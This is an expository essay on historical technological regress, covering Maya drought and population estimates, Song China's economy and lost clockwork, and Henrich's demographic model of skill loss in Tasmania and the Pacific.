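In northern Yucatán, by contrast, builders in the Puuc hills were especially busy between about 850 and 925, and Chichén Itzá, farther east, became the most powerful city in the region. This is hard to reconcile with the popular explanation that drought destroyed the Maya, because the north is the drier end of the peninsula. North-western Yucatán gets about 300 to 600 millimetres of rain a year, compared with 1,200 to 1,600 in the south-east.

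### A stalagmite from Yucatán

Climate records have long suggested that the ninth and tenth centuries were dry, but earlier studies could not determine when the droughts came or how long they lasted, according to Eos' *Major Droughts Coincided with Classic Maya Collapse*. A stalagmite from Grutas Tzabnah, a cave near several large northern sites, has allowed researchers to date them much more precisely. In *Classic Maya response to multiyear seasonal droughts in Northwest Yucatán, Mexico*, James, Carolin and colleagues (2025) used the oxygen in its layers to reconstruct past rainfall.

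Rain contains ordinary oxygen and a heavier form, oxygen-18. In Yucatán the share of oxygen-18 is lower in the wet season, and higher when the summer rains are poor. The rock above the cave is seven metres thick, so rainwater drips through in about a month and deposits its oxygen in the stalagmite. The stalagmite grew one visible layer a year, each about a millimetre thick. James and colleagues drilled about twelve samples from each layer, 2,449 in total, and used the sample with the lowest share of oxygen-18 to represent that year's wet season. They counted the layers like tree rings and tied the count to the calendar with 15 dates from the decay of uranium into thorium. The calendar dates could be wrong by six years either way, but the lengths of the droughts and the gaps between them are much more certain.

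The researchers defined an extreme drought as three or more consecutive years in which even the wettest season was more than one standard deviation drier than average. Eight such droughts occurred between 871 and 1021. The longest lasted 13 years, from about 929 to 942. No drought in Yucatán's written records from 1500 to 1900 lasted more than ten years. The cave's chemistry does not allow a reliable estimate of how much less rain fell, so the study measures the droughts' duration better than their severity.

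Such droughts could have killed people. The study cites an estimate that maize, beans and squash all produce too little food after one missed wet season. Famines that followed droughts under Spanish rule cut the Maya population by an estimated 20 to 50 per cent.

The link to political events is less clear. At Uxmal, the main city of the Puuc hills, the dated inscriptions run from 895 to 907. The stalagmite shows a four-year drought starting in about 894, followed by one wet year and then five more dry ones. Uxmal's rulers seem to have built their monuments during some of the worst weather of the period, although a six-year shift in the dating would change that conclusion. Another drought began in about 912, and the 13-year one in 929. Uxmal's political system ended in about 950. James and colleagues suggest that the repeated droughts gradually weakened the city. The Puuc hills have no rivers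 or natural wells, so people relied on rain stored in cisterns and reservoirs, which a few dry years in a row could empty.

Chichén Itzá lasted longer. It drew tribute from a wide area and may have imported maize, and it faced only three multi-year droughts between 942 and 1022. It probably declined between 1025 and 1050. The stalagmite had stopped growing by then, possibly because too little water was reaching it, but another from Belize shows a severe dry period at the same time.

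The new record begins in 871, after the last known dates at Palenque, Copán and Tikal, so it cannot show whether drought started the collapse of the southern cities. An earlier study of another stalagmite from the same cave covers the early ninth century, but with only about one measurement a year, too few to separate wet seasons from dry ones. Drought is a plausible cause of the northern decline and probably made things worse in the south, but it does not explain why the south, the wetter region, emptied first.

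### Counting houses from the air

Forest hides most Maya settlements, so archaeologists now map them with lidar, in which an aircraft fires laser pulses at the ground and times their return. Enough pulses pass between the leaves to reveal the shape of the ground, including the low platforms on which people built their houses.

In *Ancient lowland Maya complexity as revealed by airborne laser scanning* (2018), Canuto, Estrada-Belli and colleagues counted 61,480 structures in northern Guatemala, about 29 per square kilometre. They estimated a peak density of 80 to 120 people per square kilometre. Extending that density to the wider lowlands gave a total of 7 to 11 million people. Estrada-Belli told National Geographic, in *Laser Scans Reveal Maya "Megalopolis" Below Guatemalan Jungle*, that most people had previously been comfortable with an estimate of about 5 million.

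His team raised the estimate again in 2025. Tulane University's *Ancient Maya population may have topped 16 million, Tulane research shows* gives the new range as 9.5 to 16 million people between AD 600 and 900 in an area of 95,000 square kilometres, or about 100 to 168 people per square kilometre. The widely reported increase of 45 per cent compares the upper ends of the two ranges; the lower end rose by 36 per cent. Most of the change came from the northern part of the study area, which turned out to be more urban than the team had thought.

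One objection to the earlier work was that the aircraft had mostly flown over places already known for their ruins. In Tulane University's *Have we found all the major Maya cities?*, Luke Auld-Thomas describes the worry that the densely settled areas around large sites such as Tikal were exceptions, and that the rest of the lowlands was far more rural. The 2025 study partly addresses this by including lidar data that NASA had collected for environmental research.

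Lidar also cannot show when people lived in a house, or whether a mound was a house at all. Suppose a survey finds 100 mounds, and each occupied house held four people. If 80 of the mounds were houses and 85 per cent of those were occupied at the same time, the population was 272. If 60 were houses and 70 per cent were occupied at once, it was 168. Popular Archaeology's *Lidar survey ‘compels’ revaluation of aspects of ancient Maya society* reports that Anabel Ford and Sherman Horn warned in 2018 against relying on lidar without surveys on the ground. The wide range in the 2025 estimate probably reflects much of this uncertainty, so 16 million is best read as an upper limit.

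A higher estimate of the peak population also makes the later fall look larger, though lidar provides no new evidence about how many people remained in 1000. The fall was enormous on any estimate. In 1950 the Guatemalan department of Petén, which contains Tikal, had fewer than 20,000 inhabitants, or about one for every two square kilometres. Settlers have moved in since the 1960s, but its density is still only about 15 people per square kilometre.

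### Maya survival and the empty heartland

Many archaeologists dislike the word "collapse" for what happened to the Maya. According to The Guardian's *Apocalypse no* (2026), scholars long debated why Maya civilisation collapsed, but many now ask how the Maya survived. Live Science's *Maya civilization had 16 million people at peak, new study finds* (2025) reports that about 8 million Maya live in southern Mexico and Central America today. They speak around thirty related languages. Farmers in Yucatán still clear and burn their fields in the dry season and plant before the rains, as their ancestors did. An independent Maya kingdom survived in Petén itself until Spanish troops took its island capital in 1697.

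The objection is right that the Maya and their culture survived, but the southern kingdoms still collapsed, and survival elsewhere does not make the loss of their cities any smaller. Cline (2024) makes a similar point about the Bronze Age in *Resilience and Rebirth*, arguing that speaking only of "transformation" risks playing down the misery of those who lived through it.

Maya writing also survived the fall of the southern kingdoms, unlike Linear B. Northern scribes were still making books on astronomy and ritual when the Spanish arrived in the sixteenth century. Mental Floss' *5 Misconceptions About the Maya Civilization* notes that the Spanish destroyed much of this literature as heretical. Only four books are known today. The conquest ended the writing tradition, and scholars had to decipher the script in the twentieth century.

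The Maya thus had connected neighbours who had kept the important knowledge, as Greece had in Phoenicia and Western Europe later had in Constantinople and Baghdad. The Maya's neighbours also spoke related languages. Some of the old improvements to the land survived as well. Houk, Thompson and Estrada-Belli (2025), in *Lidar, Landscape Engineering, and Landscape History at Chan Chich, Belize*, found terraces, canals and field walls still visible 1,200 years after the Maya abandoned the site. A lack of knowledge therefore cannot explain why people did not return to the region in large numbers.

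The size of the population loss explains part of the difference from Greece. A population growing at Murray's 0.3 per cent a year needs about 230 years to recover from a fall of half, but about 1,000 years to recover from a fall of 95 per cent. Greece kept enough people to repopulate the land through ordinary growth. If the southern lowlands lost 95 per cent of their people by 900, even steady growth at that rate would have restored only about a third of the old population by 1500, shortly before European diseases arrived.

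But the Spanish found far fewer people there than that, so something else must have discouraged settlement. Lack of water was probably part of the reason. Tikal has no river, and its people had survived the dry season by maintaining large shared reservoirs. A few families moving back into the forest could plant maize on an old terrace, but they could not easily restore the reservoirs. Trade had also shifted towards the north and the coasts, where merchants travelled by canoe, so settlers had little reason to try.

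## China after the Song dynasty

China lost its economic and technical lead without its cities emptying as the Maya cities had. Its people kept their writing and their towns, and for most of the period they lived under a single government. Around 1100 the Song dynasty (960–1279) ruled about 115 million people, more than even the high estimate for the Roman Empire. Broadberry and Zhai (2025), in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, think the region around its capital, Kaifeng, was probably the richest in the world. By 1840 China was poor, and historians disagree about when and why this changed.

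### China around 1100

Kaifeng was about as large as Rome had been at its height. Printers produced books from carved wooden blocks, and in the 1040s an artisan named Bi Sheng made movable type from baked clay. In Sichuan, where people used iron coins too heavy to carry far, merchants issued paper receipts for coins left with them. The government took over the business in the 1020s and became the first government to issue paper money. By 1094 engineers working for the official Su Song had completed a water-driven astronomical clock about twelve metres high.

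Song China used iron widely, for nails, tools, Buddhist statues, the chains of suspension bridges and army armour in three standard sizes (Asia for Educators, *Song Dynasty China*). As wood ran short, ironworkers began to burn coal. Wagner (2001), in *Blast Furnaces in Song–Yuan China*, translates a poem by Su Shi about coal found near the city of Xuzhou in the winter of 1078–79, which local smelters were using to make weapons. Three cast-iron objects of the period have radiocarbon ages of 11,500 to 13,800 years. These ages are impossibly high because the iron contains carbon from coal, which is so old that it has no radiocarbon left. Founders might have burned the coal only when they remelted the iron for casting, but Wagner thinks the large blast furnaces very probably used it too.

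### How much iron?

The best-known figure for the Song economy is an estimate of iron output in 1078. Robert Hartwell (1962), in *A Revolution in the Chinese Iron and Coal Industries*, put taxed output at about 75,000 tons and thought untaxed output might have been just as large. He later estimated the total at 125,000 tons, which Asia for Educators repeats as fact.

Hartwell worked from two lists of the iron that officials received. He concluded that one covered officially regulated works and the other private producers, because one southern region delivered a third of a ton on one list and over 203 tons on the other. Earlier scholars had thought that both lists covered the same producers. Together the lists come to about 7,240 tons. Hartwell treated this as a 10 per cent tax and multiplied it by ten, then added 2,166 tons for works whose receipts were missing. The iron that officials recorded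 is only about 5 per cent of his highest figure, 150,000 tons.

Hartwell's evidence for multiplying by ten included a comparison from Xuzhou. The 1078 list shows receipts of 206 tons there, but in 1084 officials expected to get 2,340 tons for making coins. Smelters near Xuzhou had started using coal between those dates, so some of the difference could be real growth. Hartwell considered this in *Markets, Technology, and the Structure of Enterprise* (1966) and thought the increase too large for so few years. He also estimated output at a group of 36 smelters from their workforce and probable furnaces, and got about seven times the figure implied by the tax return. That calculation relies partly on how much Chinese miners and furnacemen produced in the early twentieth century. The same article dates one of the two lists to 1064–67, so the 1078 total combines figures from different decades.

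Wagner calls Hartwell's method "seriously flawed", though he finds the result quite credible. Liu Sen added up the iron that the government bought or used for coins and got 13,500 tons, or about 0.14 kilograms per person, against 1.2 on Hartwell's figure. If Roman Britain had two or three million people, its 2,200 tons a year come to roughly one kilogram per person, so Hartwell's total is not unreasonably high. Liu's seems too low for the whole country because it leaves out iron that farmers and townspeople bought. Output was probably well above 13,500 tons, but the tax lists cannot show how far above.

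### Output per head

The dispute over iron makes little difference to estimates of the whole economy, since iron was well under 1 per cent of it. Broadberry, Guan and Li (2018), in *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, estimated Chinese output for every tenth year from 980 to 1840, with two long gaps, and extended the comparison with Europe to 1850. They used official histories, tax and population registers, private histories and local gazetteers, a kind of district encyclopedia.

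They calculated farm output by multiplying the area of cultivated land by the average grain yield. For industry they used figures for iron, copper and salt, and assumed that cloth production grew with population. Services include trade, which they estimated from the volume of goods sold, and government, which they estimated from the pay of soldiers and officials. They set each series at 100 in 1840 and combined the three sectors according to their shares of output in that year. In 1020, for example, farm output was 22.7, industry 11.4 and services 17.2, so total output was

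0.661 × 22.7 + 0.081 × 11.4 + 0.258 × 17.2 = 20.4

Population was 12.0 on the same scale, so output per head was 170, or 70 per cent higher than in 1840. The table gives the revised figures from *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry, Guan and Li, 2021), a reply to a critic.

| Year | Population | Total output | Output per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 980 | 9 | 13 | 138 |
| 1020 | 12 | 20 | 170 |
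| 1120 | 30 | 37 | 122 |
| 1400 | 17 | 22 | 128 |
| 1620 | 35 | 48 | 136 |
| 1700 | 34 | 58 | 172 |
| 1840 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Output per head peaked around 1020, well before the iron boom and Su Song's clock, and had fallen by 28 per cent by 1120. There are no usable figures between 1120 and 1400. During that period the Jurchens, a people from Manchuria, conquered the north, and the Mongols then conquered the whole country. Output per head changed little under the Ming dynasty (1368–1644). It rose to a second peak around 1700, early in the Qing dynasty (1644–1911), then fell by about two fifths in 140 years.

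Peter Solar, in *China's GDP* (2021), pointed out that the original figures implied a government share of over 35 per cent of the economy in the early Ming, when European governments in peacetime rarely spent more than 10 per cent. Broadberry and colleagues accepted the point, and their correction lowered estimated output per head under the Ming by 14 per cent on average.

Solar's other objection, which is harder to fix, is that grain and population directly or indirectly account for over 92 per cent of the original estimate. If historians estimated English output from those two series alone, they would find almost no growth in output per head over six centuries, whereas fuller records show that it tripled. The method could therefore miss gains from specialisation and trade, which many historians consider the main achievement of the Song. Broadberry and colleagues reply that China was plainly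 poor and agricultural in the mid-nineteenth century, so the estimates cannot have missed growth like England's by then. This is a good defence of the end of the series, but it does not show how rich China was under the Song.

The peak around 1700 is the most doubtful part. It depends on a low population estimate of 138 million, and one of the higher alternatives would remove it. In a follow-up also called *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, Solar objected that the reply had largely dismissed his concerns about population. Deng and O'Brien (2021) criticize the whole enterprise in *The Kuznetsian Paradigm for the Study of Modern Economic History*. In earlier work, they doubted that anyone could convert China's many local land measures into a common unit.

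Estimates of when Europe overtook China depend partly on that peak. Broadberry and Zhai compare the richest region of each and find that the Yangzi delta was level with Italy around 1400 and fell decisively behind north-western Europe only after 1700. Solar thinks that if there was no such peak, a gradual divergence may have begun in the fifteenth or sixteenth century.

### Was it regress?

On these estimates, output per head fell by about 40 per cent between 1020 and 1840, while total output grew nearly fivefold and population more than eightfold. Some of that growth came from new territory, but most of the added land was thinly settled.

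"Regress" fairly describes the fall in income, but not what happened to farming technique. Average grain yields rose from a little over 200 *jin* per *mu* under the Northern Song (the Song dynasty before 1127) to 326 in 1812. A *jin* is about half a kilogram, and a *mu* is a sixth of an acre. Over the same centuries, cultivated land per person fell from about nine *mu* to three. A typical farmer in 1840 could get more from a field than his ancestors had, but he had much less land.

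Broadberry and Zhai tried to separate changes in technique from the effects of crowding. They subtracted the weighted growth of labour, education, capital and land from the growth of total output. The remainder, called total factor productivity, should show how efficiently people used these inputs. It grew by 0.13 per cent a year under the Northern Song and shrank by 0.18 per cent a year under the Ming, which looks like a clear loss of inventiveness.

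However, the contrast depends on their measure of education, the number of book titles. Their figures for this begin only in 1131, after the Northern Song had ended, and they entered no growth for that dynasty. For the Ming they entered rapid growth, so their formula attributes less of the rise in output to productivity. If education had kept pace with population in both periods, the formula would give productivity growth of −0.04 per cent for the Northern Song and +0.03 per cent for the Ming. The estimates therefore cannot show that Chinese technique advanced under one dynasty and declined under the other, and the history of particular techniques is better evidence.

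### Su Song's clock

Chinese emperors claimed to rule in harmony with the heavens, so the court employed astronomers and restricted private study of astronomy. Su Song's tower had a bronze instrument on its roof for observing the stars and a turning star globe inside, while wooden figures announced the hours. Water flowed at a steady rate into a scoop on the rim of a large wheel. When the scoop was heavy enough, it tripped a lever that let the wheel turn by one scoop and then stopped it again. The wheel therefore moved in equal steps, much like the gears that an escapement controls in a mechanical clock.

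In 1127 the Jurchens took Kaifeng, dismantled Su Song's clock and carried it to what is now Beijing. They set up its instruments again, but the driving machinery wore out and nobody managed to replace it. The Song court, which had fled south, asked Su Song's son Su Xie to build another from his father's writings. He failed, and suspected that his father had deliberately left out essential details. The philosopher Zhu Xi also studied the design but did not produce a working clock.

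Su Song's illustrated book survived, and a southern printer issued it in 1172. In the 1950s Joseph Needham, Wang Ling and Derek de Solla Price used it to work out the clock's mechanism, and engineers have since built working reconstructions. Skilled officials who had lost the original builders could not rebuild the clock from the book, but these modern readers already understood clockwork.

The invasion caused this loss, but the technique could already have been lost easily. An earlier clock, built by Zhang Sixun in the 970s, had fallen into disuse after he died. As with Linear B in Greece, very few people had the skill, and they had one main customer. Water-driven timekeeping in general continued, and the astronomer Guo Shoujing built an elaborate device for the Mongol emperor Kublai Khan in the thirteenth century.

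### Testing the explanations against the dates

The Mongols finished conquering northern China in 1234 and the south in 1279. Between 1120 and 1400, population fell by about 43 per cent and total output by 40 per cent, and neither passed its Song level again until about 1500 or shortly afterwards. This could count as an economic collapse in its own right, depending on how quickly it happened, but people in 1400 were no poorer on average than in 1120. The clock was lost a century before the Mongols arrived, and Hartwell thinks the important iron mines near Xuzhou probably closed after the twelfth century. Wagner describes more than 50 smelting sites in one Manchurian district under Jurchen rule, so ironmaking did not end everywhere. The conquests explain the loss of people and probably of some northern industry, but not a fall in incomes that came after 1700.

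Others blame the Ming. Norberg (2025), in *Why Civilizations Flourish—and Fail*, argues that the dynasty banned foreign trade altogether in reaction against Song openness. That overstates the ban, because official missions continued to trade and the government allowed private voyages again from 1567. Foreign trade was also less than 1 per cent of China's output before 1800, according to Broadberry and colleagues, and estimated output per head did not fall under the Ming. Closing the ports could still have kept out useful ideas, and the effect would not show up in output figures for a long time. The case against Ming monetary policy is clearer, because the early Ming government issued so many paper notes that they became nearly worthless and people turned to silver.

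Population pressure fits the changes in income much better. Output per head fell while population multiplied by 2.5 between 1020 and 1120, and fell again while population tripled after 1700. Output per head rose in the seventeenth century, when war and famine killed perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the people. The Malthusian formula predicts this pattern, though the fit is close partly because the estimates consist largely of farmland and grain yields divided by population.

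The historian Mark Elvin extended the argument to technology in *The Pattern of the Chinese Past* (1973). He suggested that cheap labour and scarce materials gave people little reason to invent labour-saving machines. The timing fits this version less well. China had only about 72 million people in 1400, so labour should have been relatively scarce, but no burst of invention followed. The Song burst of invention came during some of the fastest population growth in the whole series.

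A final group of explanations concerns unified rule. Joel Mokyr argued in *The Lever of Riches* (1990) that the Chinese state had promoted new techniques and later lost interest, with no rival government to take over the role. Yasheng Huang, in *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (2023), counted the inventions recorded in Needham's history of Chinese science and divided the total for each period by population. He found the highest rate between about 220 and 581, when China was divided, and a long decline after the Sui dynasty reunited it and introduced civil service examinations. Huang thinks the examinations drew talented people into government and taught them to conform.

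If Huang is right, China's inventiveness was declining long before the Song, and Mongol and Ming policies came too late to have started the decline. But dividing by population is questionable, because an invention needs to happen only once. A country that doubles its population and makes the same number of inventions gets half the score, though its people have as many new techniques to use. The counts also depend on which texts survived and how Needham dated them.

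The Song period gives the competition argument some support, since the dynasty always had armed rivals to the north. The southern Song and the Jurchens both developed gunpowder weapons quickly during their wars after 1127. From 1279 China usually had one government. But unity alone cannot be the explanation, because earlier united dynasties had also produced major inventions. The examinations alone cannot be the explanation either, because they were already central to government when Su Song, who had passed them himself, built his clock.

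The economist Justin Lin, whose argument Broadberry and Zhai summarise, thinks China excelled while inventions came from the experience of farmers and craftsmen, but that its bureaucracy and ideological unity kept it from moving on to systematic experiment. This explanation fits the late date of the divergence and does not require Chinese technique to have declined. Wagner, in *The traditional Chinese iron industry and its modern fate*, judges that China had the world's largest and most efficient iron industry until about 1700. In that industry, at least, China lost its lead mainly because Europeans began to improve much faster.

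## How small populations lose skills: Tasmania and the polar Inuit

Even a country as populous as Song China could lose a skill that very few people had, such as building Su Song's clock. A technique survives if enough people practise it and teach it well. Technological regress happens when a generation doesn't learn something that its parents or grandparents could do. The risk is greatest for small, isolated groups without writing, because few people practise any one skill and outsiders cannot reteach it if it is lost.

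### The polar Inuit

The polar Inuit, or Inughuit, live in north-western Greenland, farther north than almost anyone else. In the mid-nineteenth century they numbered perhaps 150 to 250, and ice separated them from other Inuit. According to traditions that the explorer Knud Rasmussen recorded in the early 1900s, an epidemic had killed many of the older people, and mourners had buried the dead with their kayaks. The survivors did not know how to build new ones. They also had no bows and arrows for hunting caribou, and no leisters, the pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing.

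In the early 1860s a party of Inuit migrants from Baffin Island, in what is now Canada, reached the polar Inuit and taught them to make all three. Their new kayaks resembled those of Baffin Island more than those of western Greenland, which suggests that they copied the visitors' design instead of reviving their own.

The recovery is better documented than the loss. Historians usually date the epidemic to the 1820s, but the British naval officer John Ross met the polar Inuit in 1818 and reported that they already had no boats. Either the epidemic came earlier, or the kayak disappeared for another reason, perhaps because colder weather left too little open water to make it worth building. Still, people took up the kayak again soon after they had teachers, so by then they had a use for it but didn't know how to make it.

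### What disappeared in Tasmania

The best-known case of regress is Tasmania, which people walked to from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas flooded the land they had crossed and left a strait about 200 kilometres wide. As far as anyone knows, the Tasmanians then had no contact with other people until Europeans arrived.

By then the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, according to the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). People across the strait had most of these and hundreds more, including nets, spear-throwers, boomerangs and axes with ground edges. In a comparison of 23 foraging peoples, the Tasmanians tied for the simplest food-getting equipment with the Tiwi, who also lived on islands and had little contact with the Australian mainland.

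Henrich describes the missing tools as "likely lost, or never developed". If mainlanders invented a tool after the strait formed, Tasmanians didn't lose it, because they never had it. But archaeologists have direct evidence that Tasmanians lost bone tools. At Rocky Cape, on the north coast, they found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers about 7,000 years old, and one for every fifteen in layers about 4,000 years old. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago.

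Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites at about the same time, around 3,800 years ago. Before that, fish may have supplied about a fifth of the meat people ate. Early European visitors reported that Tasmanians were astonished to see them catch fish and refused to eat any.

The evidence for clothing is weaker. Tasmanians wore wallaby skins over their shoulders and rubbed grease and ochre on their bodies, while people in southern Australia wore possum-skin cloaks. Wear on some of the old bone tools suggests people used them to make warmer clothes, but no such clothes have survived.

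Nineteenth-century writers called the Tasmanians primitive relics of the Stone Age, a belief that suited colonists who were taking their land. As late as 1977 the archaeologist Rhys Jones, who had excavated Rocky Cape, wrote of a "slow strangulation of the mind". This view was offensive and also wrong, because Tasmanians kept inventing things during their isolation. They made smaller, finer stone tools from materials found farther away, and about 4,000 years ago they began to visit offshore islands, probably on a new kind of canoe-raft. A count of hunting and fishing tools also leaves out their songs, stories and ceremonies. Colonisation killed most of the population in the nineteenth century, but thousands of Aboriginal Tasmanians live in Tasmania today.

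### Henrich's model

Henrich assumes that Tasmanians had the same mental abilities as everyone else and explains their loss of skills by the small number of people they could learn from. In his model, each learner tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most do worse than the person they copy, but a few do better through luck or experiment.

The model also includes a copying loss, α, which is how far the most common result falls below the expert's skill, and a spread, β, which is how much results differ between learners. Henrich assumes the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, whose average lies 0.577β above its most common value.

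The expected change in average skill takes three steps to derive:

- If the most common skill in the older generation is m, the average is m + 0.577β.
- The best of N people has an expected skill of m + β(0.577 + ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm. The best person is therefore β ln N above the average.
- Everyone copies that person, and the copies average α − 0.577β below the expert.

The change in average skill, Δz, is the expert's lead minus the loss in copying:

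Δz = β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill holds steady when this equals zero, which happens when the number of learners is

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

Above that threshold, the best learner in each generation outdoes the old expert, so skill accumulates. Below it, even the best learner tends to fall short of the old expert, so the next generation starts from a lower level.

If α/β is 7, the threshold is exp(6.423), or about 616 learners. Each increase of 1 in α/β multiplies the threshold by 2.7, so slightly harder techniques need many more people. Henrich estimates that Tasmania, with a population of about 4,000, had 800 to 1,000 learners for a typical skill after excluding children and one sex. The table compares 800 learners with a network of 4,000.

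| Difficulty (α/β) | Threshold | Change per generation, 4,000 learners | Change per generation, 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 227 | +2.9β | +1.3β |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9β | +0.3β |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9β | −0.7β |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.1β | −1.7β |

In the model, when the network shrinks from 4,000 to 800, people keep improving at a technique of difficulty 7 but begin to lose one of difficulty 8. This can explain why Tasmanian stone tools improved while other tools disappeared, and why nobody brought the lost tools back. A gifted person might reinvent one, but the next generation would copy it badly and it would be lost again.

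The timing fits less well. Δz can also be written as β ln(N/N*). Suppose a tool becomes useless once average skill has fallen by 10β. With 800 learners and a difficulty of 8, that takes about 14 generations, or 350 years. Tasmanians kept making bone tools for at least 6,500 years after the sea cut them off, which is about 260 generations. For the decline to take that long, the number of learners must have stayed within about 4 per cent of the threshold. Henrich expects people to move to simpler versions of a tool as their skill declines, which would slow the process. But a delay this long suggests that isolation was not the only cause.

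The polar Inuit case also differs from the model because the model describes gradual loss, whereas an epidemic can kill all the experts in one winter. The model may still explain why so small a group was vulnerable. In the model, a group with 40 adult men learning to build kayaks could sustain the skill only up to a difficulty of about 4.3.

Other islanders have also lost useful skills. In 1912 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported that the people of the Torres Islands, in the south-west Pacific, had only flimsy bamboo rafts, although they had suitable materials for canoes. Their ancestors must have arrived in seaworthy canoes. People on the nearby Banks Islands had lost the canoe and were slowly relearning how to build it.

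### Pacific fishing gear

Pacific islands are a good place to test the model because the sea partly separates their populations and most islanders fish. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Kline and Boyd (2010) compared the fishing equipment of ten island groups around the time of early European contact. They counted the kinds of tools each group had and the working parts in each tool. The writer Matt Ridley gives the examples of a stick for prying clams off a reef, which has one part, and a baited crab trap, which has 16. Kline and Boyd also classed each group's contact with other islands as high or low.

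| Island group | Population | Contact | Kinds of tool | Average parts per tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malekula | 1,100 | Low | 13 | 3.2 |
| Tikopia | 1,500 | Low | 22 | 4.7 |
| Santa Cruz | 3,600 | Low | 24 | 4.0 |
| Yap | 4,791 | High | 43 | 5.0 |
| Lau (Fiji) | 7,400 | High | 33 | 5.0 |
| Trobriands | 8,000 | High | 19 | 4.0 |
| Chuuk | 9,200 | High | 40 | 3.8 |
| Manus | 13,000 | Low | 28 | 6.6 |
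| Tonga | 17,500 | High | 55 | 5.4 |
| Hawaii | 275,000 | Low | 71 | 6.6 |

In a simple fit to these figures, each doubling of population goes with about 20 per cent more kinds of tool. Hawaii has by far the largest population, but the relationship is about as steep without it. Most of the high-contact groups have more kinds of tool than low-contact groups of similar size, as the model predicts, though the Trobriands are a clear exception.

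Ten cases cannot rule out other explanations. A larger population can support more specialists, and people on a large archipelago may fish in more kinds of water. Causation could also run the other way, since better fishing gear feeds more people.

Mark Collard and colleagues found a similar result in a larger comparison, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), which covered 40 groups of small-scale farmers and herders. Population accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 per cent in the total number of parts. The risk of food shortage, the main rival explanation, did not account for significantly more of the variation.

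### Laboratory groups

Experimenters can set the size of a group, which removes the doubt about cause and effect. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) put 366 male students in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 to play a computer game, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. The players saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, which earned more if made well. After each round they could see the others' scores and choose someone to copy. Larger groups lost less of what they had seen, improved their tools more often and were more likely to keep both techniques. Small groups tended to give up the net and make only arrowheads, much as Henrich's model predicts.

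Nature reported this experiment together with another by Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2013), in which participants passed skills down a chain of ten "generations". In one test, beginners had to reproduce a picture with unfamiliar image-editing software. Performance improved steadily over the generations when each learner had five teachers from the previous generation, but not when each had only one. A second test began with people trained to tie difficult knots. Skill declined in both groups, but faster among learners with one teacher. By the last generation of each test, everyone with five teachers did better than everyone with one.

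Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data from the computer game and reached the opposite conclusion, that larger groups had done worse. The result of such a comparison depends on the measure, because a group of 16 has more chances than a group of two to produce one high score, even if nobody learns anything.

In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), participants made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four predecessors. The planes flew farther over the generations only when people saw one predecessor's work, and those people improved no more than others who practised alone. The researchers suspect that seeing several designs at once overloaded people's memory.

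The experiments therefore support a narrower claim than Henrich's, that more teachers help when learners can tell whose work is best and can understand how it was done. A student who follows a screen for an hour also learns under very different conditions from a child who spends ten years watching relatives make nets.

### Objections to the model

Dwight Read, an anthropologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, has long opposed the model. In *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012), he argued that neither the Tasmanian nor the Pacific data support it. He and others prefer to explain complicated tools by risk, arguing that people make elaborate and reliable equipment where a failed hunt can mean starvation, as in the Arctic. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) maintains that all the data on hunter-gatherer tools favour this explanation.

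The same paper objects that Henrich's model needs implausibly skilled experts. At the threshold of 616 learners, the best person has to be 6.4β above average, or five standard deviations of the Gumbel distribution. If skill followed a normal distribution, the best of 616 people would be only about three standard deviations above average. Some field evidence supports Henrich. Adrian Bell (2015) studied women in Tonga who were learning a difficult weaving technique, and found that their skills followed a Gumbel distribution. He also estimated α and β, and found that losses were plausible if the teachers were not skilled enough. Few other researchers have measured these quantities, and without measurements it is too easy to call any lost technique "difficult" after the fact.

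In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues dispute the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. Studies of small societies suggest that children learn mostly from their parents. Simulations show no link between population size and skill if children learn only from their parents or copy whatever is most common.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), reply that people usually learn first from their parents and later from anyone who is clearly better. For example, Aka foragers in central Africa say they learned most skills from a parent, but young men learn elephant hunting from great hunters. Henrich had already shown that if only some learners copy the best person, skill changes more slowly but the threshold stays the same. That calculation assumes children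 lose nothing, on average, when they copy their parents. If they do lose something, Henrich's result is weakened but not overturned. The threshold then depends roughly on how many people copy the best person, and it doubles to about 1,230 when only half of learners do.

The two sides also disagree about the evidence from living peoples. Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that tested population size against at least one other explanation. Only two supported it, and both were of food producers, not hunter-gatherers. Henrich and colleagues answer that several of the other six reused much the same data and measured the wrong population, because the model concerns everyone who shares knowledge, which may include many neighbouring groups. One data set treated nine Shoshone groups in western North America as separate populations, though they intermarried and held ceremonies together. Its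 population figures were also doubtful. It put one Californian people at 360, while another source put them at 3,900.

These faults are serious enough that the negative studies do not refute the model. But if only the connected population counts, and researchers can seldom measure it, the model is hard to test among hunter-gatherers. A 2023 paper, *Modelling effects of inter-group contact*, describes the evidence as mixed and notes a suggestion that population size may matter more among food producers.

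### Was Tasmania a case of lost skill?

Vaesen and colleagues argue that bone points are the only tools Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. People who later made woven baskets, bark canoes, waterproof shelters and shell necklaces could surely have managed that. If so, difficulty cannot explain the loss. Henrich and colleagues respond that a tool belongs to a larger set of skills. A bone point is of little use to people who no longer sew, just as a bow is useless to someone who cannot make a bowstring. This is a fair point in principle, but it depends on Tasmanians having once sewn clothing, for which the evidence is indirect.

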